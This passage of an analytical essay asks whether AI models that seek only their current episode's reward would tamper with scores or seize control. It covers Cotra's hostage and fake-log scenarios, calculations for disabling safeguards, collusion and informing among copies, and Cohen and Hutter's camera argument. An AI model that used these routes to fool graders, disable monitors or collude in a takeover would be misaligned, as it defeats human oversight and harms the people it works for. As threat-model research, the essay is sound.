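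People can make the estimate harder by setting traps. Carlsmith compares the AI to someone planning a theft or a coup in a police state, where the police keep trying to trick people into committing crimes and control much of the information people receive. Suppose a model believes an opportunity would give it a 95 per cent chance of success if it were real, but that one such opportunity in five is a trap. Its overall chance is 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.76, which is too low for a model whose threshold is 0.9. But a model with a threshold of 0.05 would go ahead unless it thought about 95 per cent of these opportunities were traps.

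Uncertainty therefore protects people best when the model is doing well at its task, and least when the task is hopeless. At a threshold of 0, the model only needs to judge that success is possible. A patient model could also wait for an opportunity that clearly wasn't a trap. Carlsmith thinks that a very cautious schemer might do so much useful safety work in the meantime that the opportunity never came. But an episode-reward seeker has to decide before the episode ends, with whatever evidence it has.

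A model that overestimates its chances of seizing control might make an attempt that has little chance of working. The attempt could still do damage, but it would probably give people a warning. A model that underestimates its chances would pass up a real opportunity, and people might conclude that it had no interest in seizing control.

### Models that avoid risk

Risk aversion makes a model less willing to gamble on a seizure, but a modest chance of success can still be enough when the certain reward is low. A risk-averse model prefers a certain 0.5 to an even chance of 0 or 1. Suppose it values a reward at its square root and f is 0. For a certain reward of 0.9, its threshold rises from 0.9 to about 0.95. For a certain reward of 0.05, the threshold rises more, from 0.05 to about 0.22, but is still low.

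These figures assume that the reward from the task is certain, as it might be when a program has passed nine tests out of ten and the developers give credit for each pass. Under all-or-nothing scoring, an expected reward of 0.9 means a 90 per cent chance of 1 and a 10 per cent chance of 0, so the honest attempt is also a gamble. If a failed seizure also yields 0, both options have the same two possible results. Even a very risk-averse model should then choose whichever is more likely to yield 1, so the threshold stays at 0.9.

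Risk aversion makes a difference again if a failed seizure scores worse than a failed task. Suppose a model weighs a score of −1 three times as heavily as a score of 1, and treats 0 as neutral. If it has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at its task, it should try to seize control only if 4p − 3 is greater than 0.9, where p is the chance that the seizure succeeds. The threshold for p is then 0.975, compared with 0.95 for a risk-neutral model. So risk aversion adds to the effect of a penalty, but under all-or-nothing scoring it makes no difference without one.

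In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) discuss myopia and risk aversion as ways to stop an advanced agent from intervening in its reward, but have concerns about both. Their idealised agent learns its goal from reward and can never rule out that people wanted the reward itself to be sent, which gives it a reason to take over the sending.

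### Models that do not strictly maximise

Some of the strongest formal results about power-seeking apply to perfect maximisers. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves conditions under which optimal behaviour tends to involve seeking power, particularly when people can shut the agent down. Agents that maximise their average reward would generally prevent people from deactivating them if they could. But a model that cares about only one episode has no such reason to avoid being shut down afterwards, and a trained language model is unlikely to find the best plan in every situation. These results are a reason to worry about increasingly strong optimisation, but we can't use them to predict how a particular model will behave when its threshold is 0.9 and it thinks its chance of success is 0.91.

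A model might settle for a good enough reward. If it is content with 0.8 and honest work will bring 0.9, it has no reason to seize control, however likely the seizure is to succeed. This would prevent the seizures that Mallen's reply allows for, where a nearly satisfied model takes over to remove a small doubt about its reward. It wouldn't help much when honest work can't bring 0.8 but seizing control might.

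Cohen and colleagues also discuss quantilisation, with reservations. A quantiliser chooses at random from among the better plans, for example the best 1 per cent of those that an ordinary, trusted worker would come up with, rather than choosing the best plan it can find. If such a worker would try to seize control once in a million tasks, the quantiliser would do so at most once in ten thousand. It is hard to get such a model from training that keeps rewarding whatever scores highest.

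A model may also never think of seizing control. Carlsmith notes that people fetching a coffee don't usually consider taking over the world to make sure they get it, and would reject the idea at once if they did. A model might likewise ignore the option because it is obviously bad. But it might also overlook a plan it would have chosen, as a thief might fail to think of an easy burglary. In that case, a hint, a longer search or a more capable successor could be enough to change its behaviour.

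A model that wants reward might also be unwilling to lie, break into computers or hurt people, which Carlsmith calls inhibition. The formula can include inhibition as an amount subtracted from the expected reward for attempting seizure. Suppose this amount is 0.2, whether or not the seizure works. With h at 0.9 and f at 0, the model's chance of success would have to exceed 1.1, which is impossible, so it would never try. With h at 0.05, the threshold would be 0.25. Even fairly weak inhibition can therefore rule out seizure on easy tasks, but on a hopeless task, inhibition would have to outweigh the whole reward to rule out seizure completely.

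## What would have to be controlled, and for how long

The chance that a seizure succeeds depends on what the model has to control and for how long. A model that needs one file to contain a 1 for ten minutes has a much easier task than a model that needs everyone to approve of its work for years. Both might want a "high reward" for the same work, but they differ in what they count as the reward and in when that reward becomes final.

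### Three meanings of reward

Cotra admits that "maximizing reward" is ambiguous, so she works through three things that Alex might want.

Alex might care about the number that ends up in Magma's records for the episode. Its copies would then have to seize the data centre, edit the number and defend the building, because people who got back in could replace it with a very negative one.

Alex might instead care that certain people enter a positive number, or write something positive, or look happy in front of a camera. Cotra imagines the copies taking these people hostage, forcing them to give high rewards and fighting off anyone who tried to rescue them.

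Alex might instead want people to believe, in the long run, that it is doing a good job. It would then have to control everything people see of its work. When they asked for bug reports, logs or the program running on a group of machines, Alex could show them impressive fake ones. Cotra finds this easier to imagine because Alex would have written almost all of the data centre's code and designed almost all of its hardware. Copies of Alex might also manipulate people's minds directly, with drugs, brain surgery or the methods of a cult, or kill the people who were hardest to fool.

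She thinks some of these wants would be harder to satisfy than others, but most would eventually lead a powerful enough Alex to seize control. However, she has in mind a model that wants its reward to stay high indefinitely. An episode-reward seeker might only want the people who grade this episode to believe the work is good when they grade it. One convincing false log could be enough for that, and this would be reward hacking rather than a seizure, because the model wouldn't have to control anybody. If it wanted people to go on believing, it would have to worry about anything that might change their minds later, such as a customer finding that the software doesn't work. So people's good opinion may be the easiest of the three things to secure for an hour, but the hardest to secure permanently.

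How long the AI must keep control matters similarly for the stored number. A commenter on Cotra's post objected that seizing the reward seems much easier than seizing control of humanity. The commenter argued that Alex could take over the data centres it runs on, or Magma itself, and saw no reason why conquering everyone else would increase its reward.

In a reply to another commenter, Cotra says that by "takeover" she means whatever the AIs would do to make sure that people couldn't regain control. For example, they would probably want to stop people from physically destroying the data centres. She describes the two sides as effectively at war, and thinks the violence might be on the scale of past conquests by technologically stronger groups, though the AIs wouldn't necessarily kill everyone.

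I think the reader is right about short periods and Cotra about long ones. A changed password and a locked door might keep engineers out for ten minutes. Over a month, the electricity company can cut the power and soldiers can enter the building. To hold out that long against a determined government, the copies would need some control over it.

Another commenter, Ben Pace, added that AIs in control would have to worry about people building a rival AI. Cotra replied that the AIs could prevent this without exterminating anyone. But a rival that takes years to build can't affect the score on a ten-minute task unless that score could still change years later.

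### How control spreads to the safeguards

Suppose a model is considering changing its stored score to 1, and the company has four safeguards. A program compares stored scores with the test logs, a filter throws out attempts that look odd, a backup system restores clean records, and an engineer reviews surprising results. If each independently has a 0.1 chance of undoing the change, the change survives with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

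If the model disables three of the safeguards beforehand, only one can still undo the change, and the chance of success rises from 0.66 to 0.9. But people may catch the model while it is disabling them. If disabling each one carries a 0.05 risk of exposure, and exposure ruins the whole attempt, the chance of success is about 0.77, which is still better than 0.66. If each carries a 0.15 risk, the chance falls to about 0.55, which is worse than leaving the safeguards alone. In this example, disabling a safeguard raises the chance of success only if the risk of exposure is below the 0.1 chance that the safeguard would undo the change.

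Disabling safeguards first can determine whether the model tries to change its score at all. A model that expects a reward of 0.7 from honest work, 1 from a successful attempt and 0 from a failed one has a seizure threshold of 0.7. It wouldn't try if the chance of success were 0.66, but it would disable three safeguards and then try if doing so raised the chance to 0.77.

A model may have to control more than the safeguards themselves, because safeguards often have their own protectors. The engineer has colleagues who would notice if she stopped answering messages, and they can call the security staff, who can call the police. To remove the 0.1 chance that the engineer would undo the change, a model might have to deal with all of these people and risk discovery each time. People would also add new safeguards once they noticed an attack, so the model might face more than the four it started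 with. This gives most models a good reason to stop after a small change or never to begin, but a model that could act faster than people respond would have a reason to keep going.

The calculation also assumes that the safeguards are independent. If all four relied on the same alarm, they would succeed or fail together, and the change would survive with probability 0.9 whether the company had four safeguards or one. Disabling three of them would then not help the model, and it would have to disable the alarm instead.

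A safeguard matters only if it acts before the score is used. Suppose the backup system runs at midnight and the engineer reviews results on Fridays. A model that cares only about the score that the training software uses this afternoon can ignore both, and its change survives with probability 0.81 even if it disables no safeguards. If the score can still change next year, all four safeguards matter, along with any that the company adds before then.

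### An agent that films its own reward

Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent might never finish protecting its reward. In an article on the technology news site The Decoder, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter illustrate the argument by asking readers to imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the number, and an agent receives whatever the camera records as its reward. The agent learns how its actions affect its reward, then picks the actions it expects to bring the most.

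In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a Hear This Idea podcast interview, Cohen says that the box is a way of assuming away other problems, including that people don't know how good the world is. When the interviewer asks why people couldn't simply tell the agent to make the world better, Cohen answers that there is no clear way to turn that sentence into a program that chooses its actions accordingly. Chatbots now follow written instructions, but developers train them to do so, partly with reward, so the question of what the reward teaches comes up again.

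The agent's past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera recorded. Because those two numbers have never differed, the agent can't tell from its records which one determines its reward. So it holds a piece of paper with a 1 on it between the box and the camera while the box shows, say, 0.6. It receives a reward of 1. It now knows that its reward doesn't always match the box, and from then on it tries to make the camera record high numbers.

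No such test could rule out the camera, because every reward reaches the agent through it.

### The assumptions behind the argument

Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent is advanced enough to think of both explanations and that it doesn't start out strongly convinced that the box is what matters.

People who doubt that training makes models want reward would object to that second assumption. Shulman's example of parents and their children suggests that a mind shaped by reward can come to care about things in the world. In a comment on Cotra's post, TurnTrout asked why neuroscientists don't wire up their own brains, since they know that brain stimulation can be highly rewarding.

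These doubts matter more for a trained language model than for the agent in the paper. That agent's designers built it to pursue reward, and it is unsure only about where the reward comes from. Training may produce a language model that doesn't pursue reward at all. If training does produce an episode-reward seeker, the camera argument gives some reason to expect that it will care more about the number that reaches the training software than about what the graders think.

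The agent must also be rational enough to test the two explanations, and the test must not risk much reward. Testing makes sense for an agent that collects many rewards and learns from each. But a language model in training is usually scored after it has finished, and never sees the score. An episode-reward seeker with a single reward would have no use for the result of a test, because the result would arrive too late to act on.

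Suppose an AI is unsure whether its reward is the number shown on a box or the number a camera reads off that box. It might still hold a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Say it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the box matters and a 40 per cent chance that the camera does, and the box shows 0.7. If it leaves the camera alone, it expects a reward of 0.7. If it holds up the paper, it gets 0.7 if the box matters and 1 if the camera does, so it expects 0.82. It doesn't need to know which explanation is right, because the paper doesn't lower its reward if the box matters.

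In real training, covering the camera might greatly reduce the reward, because a grader who noticed that a model had edited its own score would probably give it a very low one. If covering the camera made the box show 0, the average would fall to 0.4, and the model should leave the camera alone. So a short-sighted model can have a reason to interfere with its reward without any experiment, but only if people are unlikely to notice or can't respond in time.

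Cohen and Hutter also assume that an agent could gain a lot of power, and that sufficiently advanced agents would beat people in a direct contest. Barnett's objection that wars are expensive and other AIs would fight back applies here.

### Why the protection might never end

Cohen and Hutter note that even after the agent controls what the camera sees, asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans might damage the camera. The agent could always use more energy to make this a little less likely, so they expect it to build a fortress around the camera and compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth, until none is left for people to live on.

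The conclusion depends heavily on their agent wanting the camera to see a 1 forever. If the agent has a one in a thousand chance of losing control each day, its chance of losing control at some point is about 97 per cent over ten years, 3 per cent over a month and seven in a million over ten minutes.

If a stronger fortress halved the daily risk, an agent that wants control for ten years would raise its chance of success from about 3 per cent to about 16 per cent. For an agent that wants control for ten minutes, the chance would rise by only three to four in a million. A strict maximiser would still build the fortress if doing so had no drawbacks, but building it takes longer than ten minutes, and someone is likely to notice.

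The claim that an agent would interfere with its reward doesn't depend on a long horizon, but the claim that it would use up the Earth's energy does. Cohen and Hutter seem to agree that long-term planning is a large part of the danger, since they suggest that governments might ban artificial agents that use a lot of computing power to plan over the long term in environments that include people. The podcast Hear This Idea lists short-sighted agents among the designs that Cohen discusses as ways to avoid the problem, although his paper with Hutter and Osborne raises concerns about them.

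In the interview, Cohen considers the extreme case of an agent that picks each action to maximise only the next reward. He says that supervised learning, in which a program learns to give the right label to each example, could count as this. A dog learning a trick plans further ahead, since it has to be in the same room as its owner to get the treat. An episode-reward seeker could resemble either, depending on its episode. One that answers a single question for a single score has little to plan, but one that works on a research project for months might have to secure access to machines long before it could affect its score.

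The 2025 paper on superintelligent agents also assumes that reward continues forever, which is why its agent needs secure supplies of electricity and spare parts. Over a short episode, the data centre already has the electricity it needs, its parts will probably last, and an asteroid is very unlikely to hit it. People are the only serious threat left on these lists, because they can notice a problem within minutes and act on purpose. They remain a threat for as long as they can change this episode's reward.

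### When a reward becomes final

A reward might become final as soon as the episode ends. Suppose a program runs the tests when the model finishes its work, and the model cares only about the result. The model then has to control the grader for the few seconds it runs. It could do this by altering the test file or the program that computes the score, which *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes as a target for tampering. But the model has stopped acting by then, so it can't respond if an engineer steps in. Any protection has to work without the model, as a program left running in the background might. The longer the wait between the end of the work and the final score, the more the model has to arrange in advance.

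A model that wants the reward that changes its weights has to wait longer, possibly hours in a cycle like Cursor's. During that time, people can inspect the score or throw it out, so the model would need its change to the score to survive until the update. After the training software has used the score, people can still restore the old weights, but the software will still have trained the model on a reward of 1.

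How long a model would need control depends on what it wants. If it wants an event, such as a weight update with a high reward, it needs control only until the event happens. If it wants something to stay true, such as a recorded reward of 1 or people's good opinion of its work, it may need control for as long as people could change the record or their minds.

Correcting past scores can teach a model to care about its final score. Cotra doubts that Alex would learn never to cheat if Magma's staff retroactively lowered its scores for cheating. She thinks it would more likely learn not to cheat when people might find out later, and that the "reward" it wanted would become its score after all revisions.

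Suppose such a model spends ten minutes on a bug and then changes its score. It wants only the reward for those ten minutes, but people might correct that reward next week or in five years. If there is a 10 per cent chance each month that someone finds and reverses the change, it has a 28 per cent chance of lasting a year and less than a 0.2 per cent chance of lasting five. To be confident that the score will stand, the model would need lasting control over the records and over anyone who might correct them.

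Later corrections would therefore make small acts of tampering much less attractive, because people would have years to discover them. A model with no realistic hope of permanent control would have more reason to behave than if its scores became final at once, but a model that could take permanent control would have a new reason to do so. Cotra similarly says that a swift and decisive coup would still maximise reward, as long as it stopped Magma's engineers from changing the scores before they understood what Alex was planning.

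A firm deadline would remove this reason. If Magma locked every score after a week, and Alex believed this, Alex would need control for only a week. But a model's goal may not match the company's deadline. If people had only ever corrected its scores within a month, it could learn to care about either the score after a month or the final score, because both goals would have earned the same reward throughout training.

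### Would companies correct scores so late?

Peter McCluskey argued in the comments under Cotra's post that a company in a race would prefer quick training, and he expected Alex to be more short-sighted than the people running Magma. Cotra replied that late corrections needn't slow training down, because Magma could give Alex a provisional score at once and revise it as more information came in. Even if a typical episode lasted an hour, she expected Magma to work out the reward for it as late as possible, since this would make Alex better at planning ahead. McCluskey wondered whether Alex would then care about outcomes months away, which he thought was fairly close to what would make it a major danger.

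Methods published in 2026 partly support McCluskey. Solar Open 2's training software filters out old text, so a revised score for a year-old attempt would be of little use. A company can also discourage a bad habit without rewriting old scores, as Cursor did with Composer's broken tool calls. But some work, such as a research project or a business plan, can't be judged properly for months, and companies may want to use that later information. They could also keep old attempts and train a new model on them with corrected scores.

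A commenter called Not Relevant doubted that late corrections would teach Alex to want control of its records, arguing that a model that had come to value not hurting people, for example, wouldn't care about edits to an old score. Cotra answered that each correction pushes a model to care a bit more about its reward after editing, or about something that depends on that reward. Not Relevant accepted that this would make Alex look further ahead, but wasn't convinced that Alex would come to want anything other than to make people smile over the long term.

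Shulman thought that late corrections could draw short-sighted AIs into other AIs' plans, and wrote that they break "myopia as a safety property". An AI trained with them might want to raise all its past scores. It might also worry that if other AIs took over without its help, they would punish it by setting its scores low. Then even an AI that only did short tasks would have a reason to think about a future takeover.

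An episode-reward seeker wouldn't care about its scores on other episodes, but this threat could apply to its score on the current one. The threat is weak, though, because the other AIs would gain little by carrying it out after a successful takeover. And if the model wants the reward that changes its weights, a later change to its recorded score wouldn't matter to it unless somebody used the new score to train it again.

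## Whether one episode is long enough, and whether copies would help each other

A model that wants only this episode's reward has to take control before that reward becomes final. Seizing control from a company, let alone a government, would probably take longer than most episodes last. Many copies working together could do it faster, but each copy wants a high reward for itself, and reporting the others might be an easier way to get it.

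### Running out of time

Suppose a model's score depends only on what happens within a period T. An episode-reward seeker then has a reason to pursue a plan to gain power only if the plan would raise its score within T. If T is an hour and seizing the data centre would take a day, the model has no reason to begin, even if it is certain the plan would work. A model that also cared about later reward could spend the hour on the first step and continue the next day.

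Gaining a little power can still be worthwhile. Suppose a model has an hour to fix as many bugs as it can, works at a steady pace, and loses all its reward if people stop it early. It could spend 15 minutes, a quarter of its time, disabling the controls that people would use to stop it. This would be worthwhile only if it thought the chance of being stopped was more than 25 per cent. If disabling the controls took 50 minutes, the chance would have to be above 83 per cent. But if the model can write its own score, it needs no time for the bugs and only has to write the score before the hour is up.

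How long a seizure takes also depends on what earlier models have done to the company. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research worries that models which try to do well only where people can check will produce safety work that looks good but isn't, which he compares to a Potemkin village. If developers no longer know what is happening in their own project, a model might take control of it just by steering it in a direction they don't want. The copies would not have needed to plan this, since each would have cut corners for its own reward. A seizure might then take an afternoon instead of the months it would take against good defences.

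A short horizon doesn't limit the damage. A model that locks engineers out to protect its score in a ten-minute episode has no reason to let them back in afterwards, and a program it leaves behind to guard the score may keep running long after the episode ends.

### How long agents run

Most of the work that AI agents do is brief. Anthropic found that its coding agent, Claude Code, works for a median of about 45 seconds each time a user gives it something to do. The longest runs are getting longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one run in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45.

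Researchers have kept agents going for much longer, usually with help. *EdgeBench* (2026) includes 12-hour tasks, during which an agent may stop unexpectedly and need restarting. Agents often scored higher when their software kept a goal in view for the whole run. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents worked for tens of hours, but after a few hours they tended to become less active and fall into idle loops. The researchers reset them every hour, let them keep notes in files, and automatically told them to continue whenever they stopped. The agent in *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) ran for ten days and reproduced a published result, asking a person for help about two dozen times.

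None of these figures is the length of a training episode, which may cover several runs or only part of one. They also differ from the "time horizon" that researchers often quote, which *The Horizon Gap* (2026) defines as the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that an agent can complete with a fixed reliability. An agent with a time horizon of a day may finish work that would take a person a day in much less time. It may also take longer than it should, because repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026).

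The ten-day agent's weights never changed, so a model seeking the reward that training uses to adjust weights would have had nothing to gain. A model might not know this, or might act as if it were in training just in case. Mallen thinks it is quite unclear what a reward-seeker would do given striking evidence that no reward was available.

These figures make it hard to see how one copy could overpower a government within a typical episode today. They are less reassuring about smaller seizures, because doing something important doesn't always take a long run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent that took 98 actions in 22 minutes. The two that mattered were the only ones with outside effects. One renamed an account and the other sent a message to the wrong person. Carlsmith also notes that developers may well train AIs on very long episodes because companies want agents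 that can do longer jobs. Longer episodes would weaken the objection that an AI has too little time to seize control.

### Why Carlsmith is more worried about schemers

Carlsmith accepts that an episode-reward seeker may pretend to be well behaved until it can seize control of its reward process. If people would shut the model down during an episode once they realised what it wanted, it has a reason to hide its goal. In an episode lasting months, such a model could look a lot like a schemer.

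Such an AI could pass tests and later betray people without ever planning beyond the current episode. Suppose developers test it on an imitation of the computer that stores the scores. If it recognises the imitation, it leaves the scores alone, because the real graders would give tampering a low score. In a later episode, if it has access to the real computer and a good chance of success, it changes its score.

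Carlsmith still considers schemers more dangerous, partly because a takeover may not be possible within one episode. Suppose no AI will be able to take over for at least six months. An episode-reward seeker whose episode is shorter than that has no reason to help prepare a takeover. If it finds evidence that other AIs are planning one, and reporting them would raise its reward, it has a reason to report them. A schemer might work towards the takeover from the beginning.

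Carlsmith also worries about how each model would do the work people give it. An episode-reward seeker doing safety research will try to make the research look good to whoever scores it, while a schemer may try to make it fail in a way that helps AIs take over later. He compares the first to software that impresses a manager who can't program, and the second to software that secretly embezzles from the company. The manager might miss either problem, but the embezzlement is worse.

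If people can establish that an AI is an episode-reward seeker, they also know what it wants. This makes it easier to predict, and they can offer it reward for useful work that they can check. It is harder to know what to offer a schemer, because its goal could be almost anything.

Carlsmith qualifies this comparison by noting that a schemer that is very afraid of getting caught might never sabotage anything while people are in control, and would then be about as safe as an episode-reward seeker. He also focuses mainly on AIs that are roughly as capable as people, or somewhat more, and on whether people can use them to make later AIs safer. Mallen agrees that reward-seekers are safer than schemers but thinks that wildly superhuman reward-seekers would still pose an enormous risk. The two views are compatible, since a motive that does little harm in a model too weak to seize control may do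 a lot in one that can.

### Would one copy report another?

A thousand copies might be able to seize control within one episode even if a single copy couldn't. But Mallen points out that reward-seeking copies don't share a goal the way copies of a schemer would. If all the copies want more paperclips, any of them can make progress for the rest, but if each wants a high score for itself, one would be willing to inform on another to raise its own score.

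A selfish copy would report a conspiracy only if reporting earned it more reward. A program that scores a bug fix by running tests gives no extra reward for reporting, so the copy might say nothing. Suppose a copy expects a reward of 0.3 from a hard task. Other copies invite it to join a seizure that will give each participant 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. People may also have promised a reward of 1 to a copy that reports such a plan. The copy thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that they will keep this promise, and if they don't, it can go back to its task.

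| What the copy does | Expected reward if the seizure has a 90% chance | Expected reward if the seizure has a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Joins the seizure | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Reports it, with no reward for reports | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Reports it, with a promised reward of 1 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

If reporting earns no reward, the copy should join a strong plan and has no reason to report a weak one. The promised reward is enough to make it report the weak plan, but it would report the strong plan only if people convinced it that they keep such promises at least 86 per cent of the time.

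Larger groups contain more possible informers. If each of 100 copies independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting the plan, the chance that none reported it would be about 37 per cent. With 1,000 copies it would be about one in 23,000. But copies with the same weights won't decide independently. If the plan looks good to one copy, it will probably look good to others in a similar position, so a thousand copies might all keep quiet, or nearly all report at once.

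Cooperation also depends on what the copies expect of each other. A copy will think the plan has a better chance if it expects the others to keep quiet, but if it expects them to report the plan, it will expect the plan to fail and will want to report it first. Training could push these expectations either way. If developers have copies work on the same code but score each one separately, a copy that neglects its own part to help another will score lower, and training will discourage such help.

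A copy might try to avoid this problem by secretly starting new copies of itself on computers that nobody monitors. Mallen notes that the first copy could have trouble getting them to help, because a copy that believes nobody is watching probably also believes nobody will train it, so it has no obvious reward to work for. He thinks the first copy might find a way around this, or the new ones might help out of habit.

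Real models may be less selfish than this argument assumes, since some agents in July 2026 risked their own tasks for the sake of a group. But a pure episode-reward seeker would need a reason to cooperate, and other copies or outsiders could give it several.

### Copies that share a score

The simplest reason for copies to cooperate is a shared score. If a company gives a thousand copies one project and scores them together, the whole project is a single episode. Any copy that raises the score raises it for all of them, and a copy that reports the others might lower its own reward. The copies don't need to trust each other's promises as long as they believe the company scores them together, which they could learn from training.

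Mallen describes a less obvious way for this to happen. Some companies, such as Cursor, train models on the work the models do after release. They could score that work by estimating how much each action contributed to the success of the whole deployment, meaning everything the copies are doing for the company. A copy that tried to maximise this score would be trying to make the deployment score well, and might treat the deployment as its current episode. It could then cooperate with other copies for as long as the deployment lasted, which would also answer the objection that one episode is too short.

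He is uncertain about this, partly because developers wouldn't have complete deployments from which to learn to estimate each action's contribution. They would probably learn this from medium-sized tasks and hope that it carried over. Companies also have a practical reason to score copies separately, because a single score for a thousand copies gives very little information about which of them did good work.

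The copies assigned to monitor the others could still have separate scores. The other copies would then have to deceive or disable these monitors, as they would human guards.

### A seizure that raises every score

Copies with separate scores could still all gain from the same seizure. If they took control of a grader that scores all of them, they could make it give every copy a score of 1. Each copy would get its reward automatically, without relying on anyone's promise.

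But copies that stayed out would benefit too. In the example with a 90 per cent chance of success, a copy that kept quiet and carried on with its task would get 1 if the others succeeded and could still expect 0.3 if they failed. Its expected reward would be 0.93, compared with 0.9 for joining. If every copy stayed out for this reason, the seizure would never happen. Copies that knew they would all make the same choice might avoid this problem, because if one stayed out, there would be no seizure to benefit from.

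The group could instead reward only the copies that took part. But someone would have to set their scores after the seizure, and the copies in control want only their own reward. Raising the others' scores would take almost no effort, but the copies in control would gain nothing from it. The copies might solve this by writing a program in advance that raises every participant's score once the seizure succeeds. Each copy could read the program before joining, which would make the plan easier to trust, but people could also find it.

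Timing would also limit which copies took part. Suppose each copy's episode lasts an hour, the episodes start at different times, and a seizure takes 45 minutes. Only about a quarter of the copies running at the start would still be in the same episode at the end. The others would get nothing for helping unless people could still change their scores later.

Mallen expects that sufficiently capable AIs would find a way to work together. Carlsmith, discussing AIs with different goals, thinks people sometimes assume too readily that such AIs would cooperate easily, or would rather cooperate with each other than with people. His doubts apply most to AIs only somewhat more capable than people, in a world that people still control. As long as people can immediately reward a copy for reporting a planned seizure, and the seizure would probably fail, a selfish copy does better by siding with people.

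### One ambitious copy

A single copy with a longer-term goal could organise the rest. Mallen suggests that a copy might develop such a goal by chance, because someone gave it an unusually ambitious task, or because it told a small lie about its work and then needed bigger ones to cover it up. If one copy in 100,000 developed an ambitious goal, a million copies would include about ten of them. Such a copy could spread its goal through notes, messages and shared code, and short-sighted copies would have little reason to protect themselves against it. Mallen considers this the most plausible way that AIs inside a company could directly cause a catastrophic loss of control today, though he thinks all such ways are unlikely.

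The ambitious copy could promise the other copies reward for helping it take over, so it wouldn't have to change their goals. Mallen thinks they would probably believe this promise as long as the AIs looked capable of winning, because keeping it would take extremely few resources.

Once the ambitious copy has won, it no longer needs its helpers, so it may not keep its promise even if doing so would be easy. It might reward them because it will need other helpers later, or because it cares about keeping its word, but they would have to guess. They would also have to consider whether the message was a trap set by the developers. Suppose a copy thinks the ambitious copy has a 30 per cent chance of winning and, if it wins, a 90 per cent chance of keeping its promise. Helping is then worth 0.27 to it. It should refuse if it expects 0.5 from its task, and report the offer if people reliably reward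 reports. If its task is hopeless and nobody rewards reports, it should help.

Delay makes such a promise worse, since a takeover that needs a year can't raise a score that becomes final in an hour.

The ambitious copy has a better option, which is to offer something immediately, such as fixing the short-sighted copy's bug in exchange for a password. The short-sighted copy gets its high score within the hour and doesn't mind that the password will help a takeover next year. Neither copy has to trust the other for long. People could prevent the trade by noticing it before the score became final and punishing it, or by rewarding the short-sighted copy more for reporting the offer than it would gain from the bug fix. An episode-reward seeker's lack of interest in the future makes it less likely to plan a takeover, but here it also makes the seeker willing to help a person or another AI that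 is planning one, in return for a small immediate benefit.

### Reward from whoever wins

A copy might help a takeover even if nobody has offered it anything. Mallen thinks it is plausible, though quite uncertain, that whoever ends up in power will use a small part of their resources to reward AIs that had helped them. A copy that expected this might try to work out who would win and do what the winner would want.

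For this to work, a short-sighted copy would have to believe a lot: that records of its behaviour will survive, that the winner will look at them and bother to reward it, and that a reward given years later counts as reward for this episode. As with late corrections, such a late reward could matter only to a copy that wants its recorded score to be high in the end.

The winner would also have as little reason as the ambitious copy to reward its supporters, though it might do so to show other AIs that it rewards support. But developers could promise rewards too, and they have an advantage while people expect them to stay in charge. If a copy thinks that developers have a 90 per cent chance of staying in control, and that both sides are equally likely to deliver the reward if they win, it should do what the developers want. It would switch sides if it came to expect the AIs to win.

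In another version of this idea, a copy might suspect that a takeover has already happened, and that the AIs that won are now running a simulation of the past in which they reward copies that support the takeover. It could then expect its reward within the current episode. Carlsmith calls this highly speculative. The copy would have to accept disputed views about how to reason from its own existence, and believe that AIs of this kind, rather than people or someone else, were running the simulation. It could just as easily suspect that its developers were testing its loyalty. The argument is a reason to worry about models that speculate in this way, but not much reason to expect a typical episode-reward seeker to help a takeover.

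### What a catastrophe would need

If episodes are short, scores become final quickly, and each copy has its own score, an AI would have to be extraordinarily capable to cause a catastrophe by itself. Before the episode ended, it would have to overpower everyone who could intervene, or find that earlier models had already weakened their defences. Many copies would help only if their episodes overlapped and each copy trusted the plan to succeed more than it trusted people to reward it for reporting the plan. Under these conditions, there could be many small, local seizures of the reward process before a large one.

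Copies need to trust each other much less when they share a score over a long episode. A thousand copies on a months-long project would have time to prepare, would all gain from success, and would have no reason to report each other. If they also ran most of the company's computers, and expected to score higher by seizing control than by finishing the project, the argument for a catastrophe would hold even if none of them wanted anything beyond the project.

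Short episodes don't protect against a copy, or a person, with longer-term plans who can offer reward now in exchange for help. Copies that want only this episode's reward would then supply labour and passwords for a takeover they don't otherwise care about. The outcome could be just as bad for people, but a copy that wanted only this episode's reward could not have caused it alone.

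## Whether training on reward produces a model that wants reward

In the last few examples, the copies wanted a high score by assumption. Real training might not produce a model that wants one. Training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, and a model could behave that way without wanting the score.

### What a reward strengthens

In 2022, Alex Turner made the best-known objection to the idea that training on reward produces a model that wants reward. He argued that a reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it, and that this thinking need not be about reward. His argument was about policy-gradient methods.

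One of Turner's examples is an AI whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. When the trainer presses the button, the AI has been dealing with rubbish and bins, so training strengthens routines such as picking up rubbish when it sees some. The AI may later learn that the button changes its behaviour. Turner sees no reason why it would then seize the button, because thoughts about the button never guided the actions that training strengthened.

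A model selected for high reward need not want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always comes with reward. If an AI collects rubbish only in a blue room, it gets reward only when the walls are blue, but few people would expect it to end up wanting blue walls. Similarly, evolution selected people's ancestors for passing on their genes, yet most people don't make that their aim in life.

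Some learning methods are proven to eventually find the behaviour with the highest reward, but the proofs assume that the agent explores far more than any real agent could. Turner points out that a person who learned this way would cross the world for cocaine if the drug were rewarding enough. People who never try cocaine are never reinforced for taking it, and an AI that never tampers with its reward during training is likewise never reinforced for tampering.

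Turner adds that a capable AI would deliberately avoid the button, because pressing it would turn the AI into something that no longer cared about rubbish. That reason doesn't apply to a short-sighted model, since an AI that only wants the room clean by five o'clock doesn't care what it will want at six. But it has a simpler reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it doesn't clean the room.

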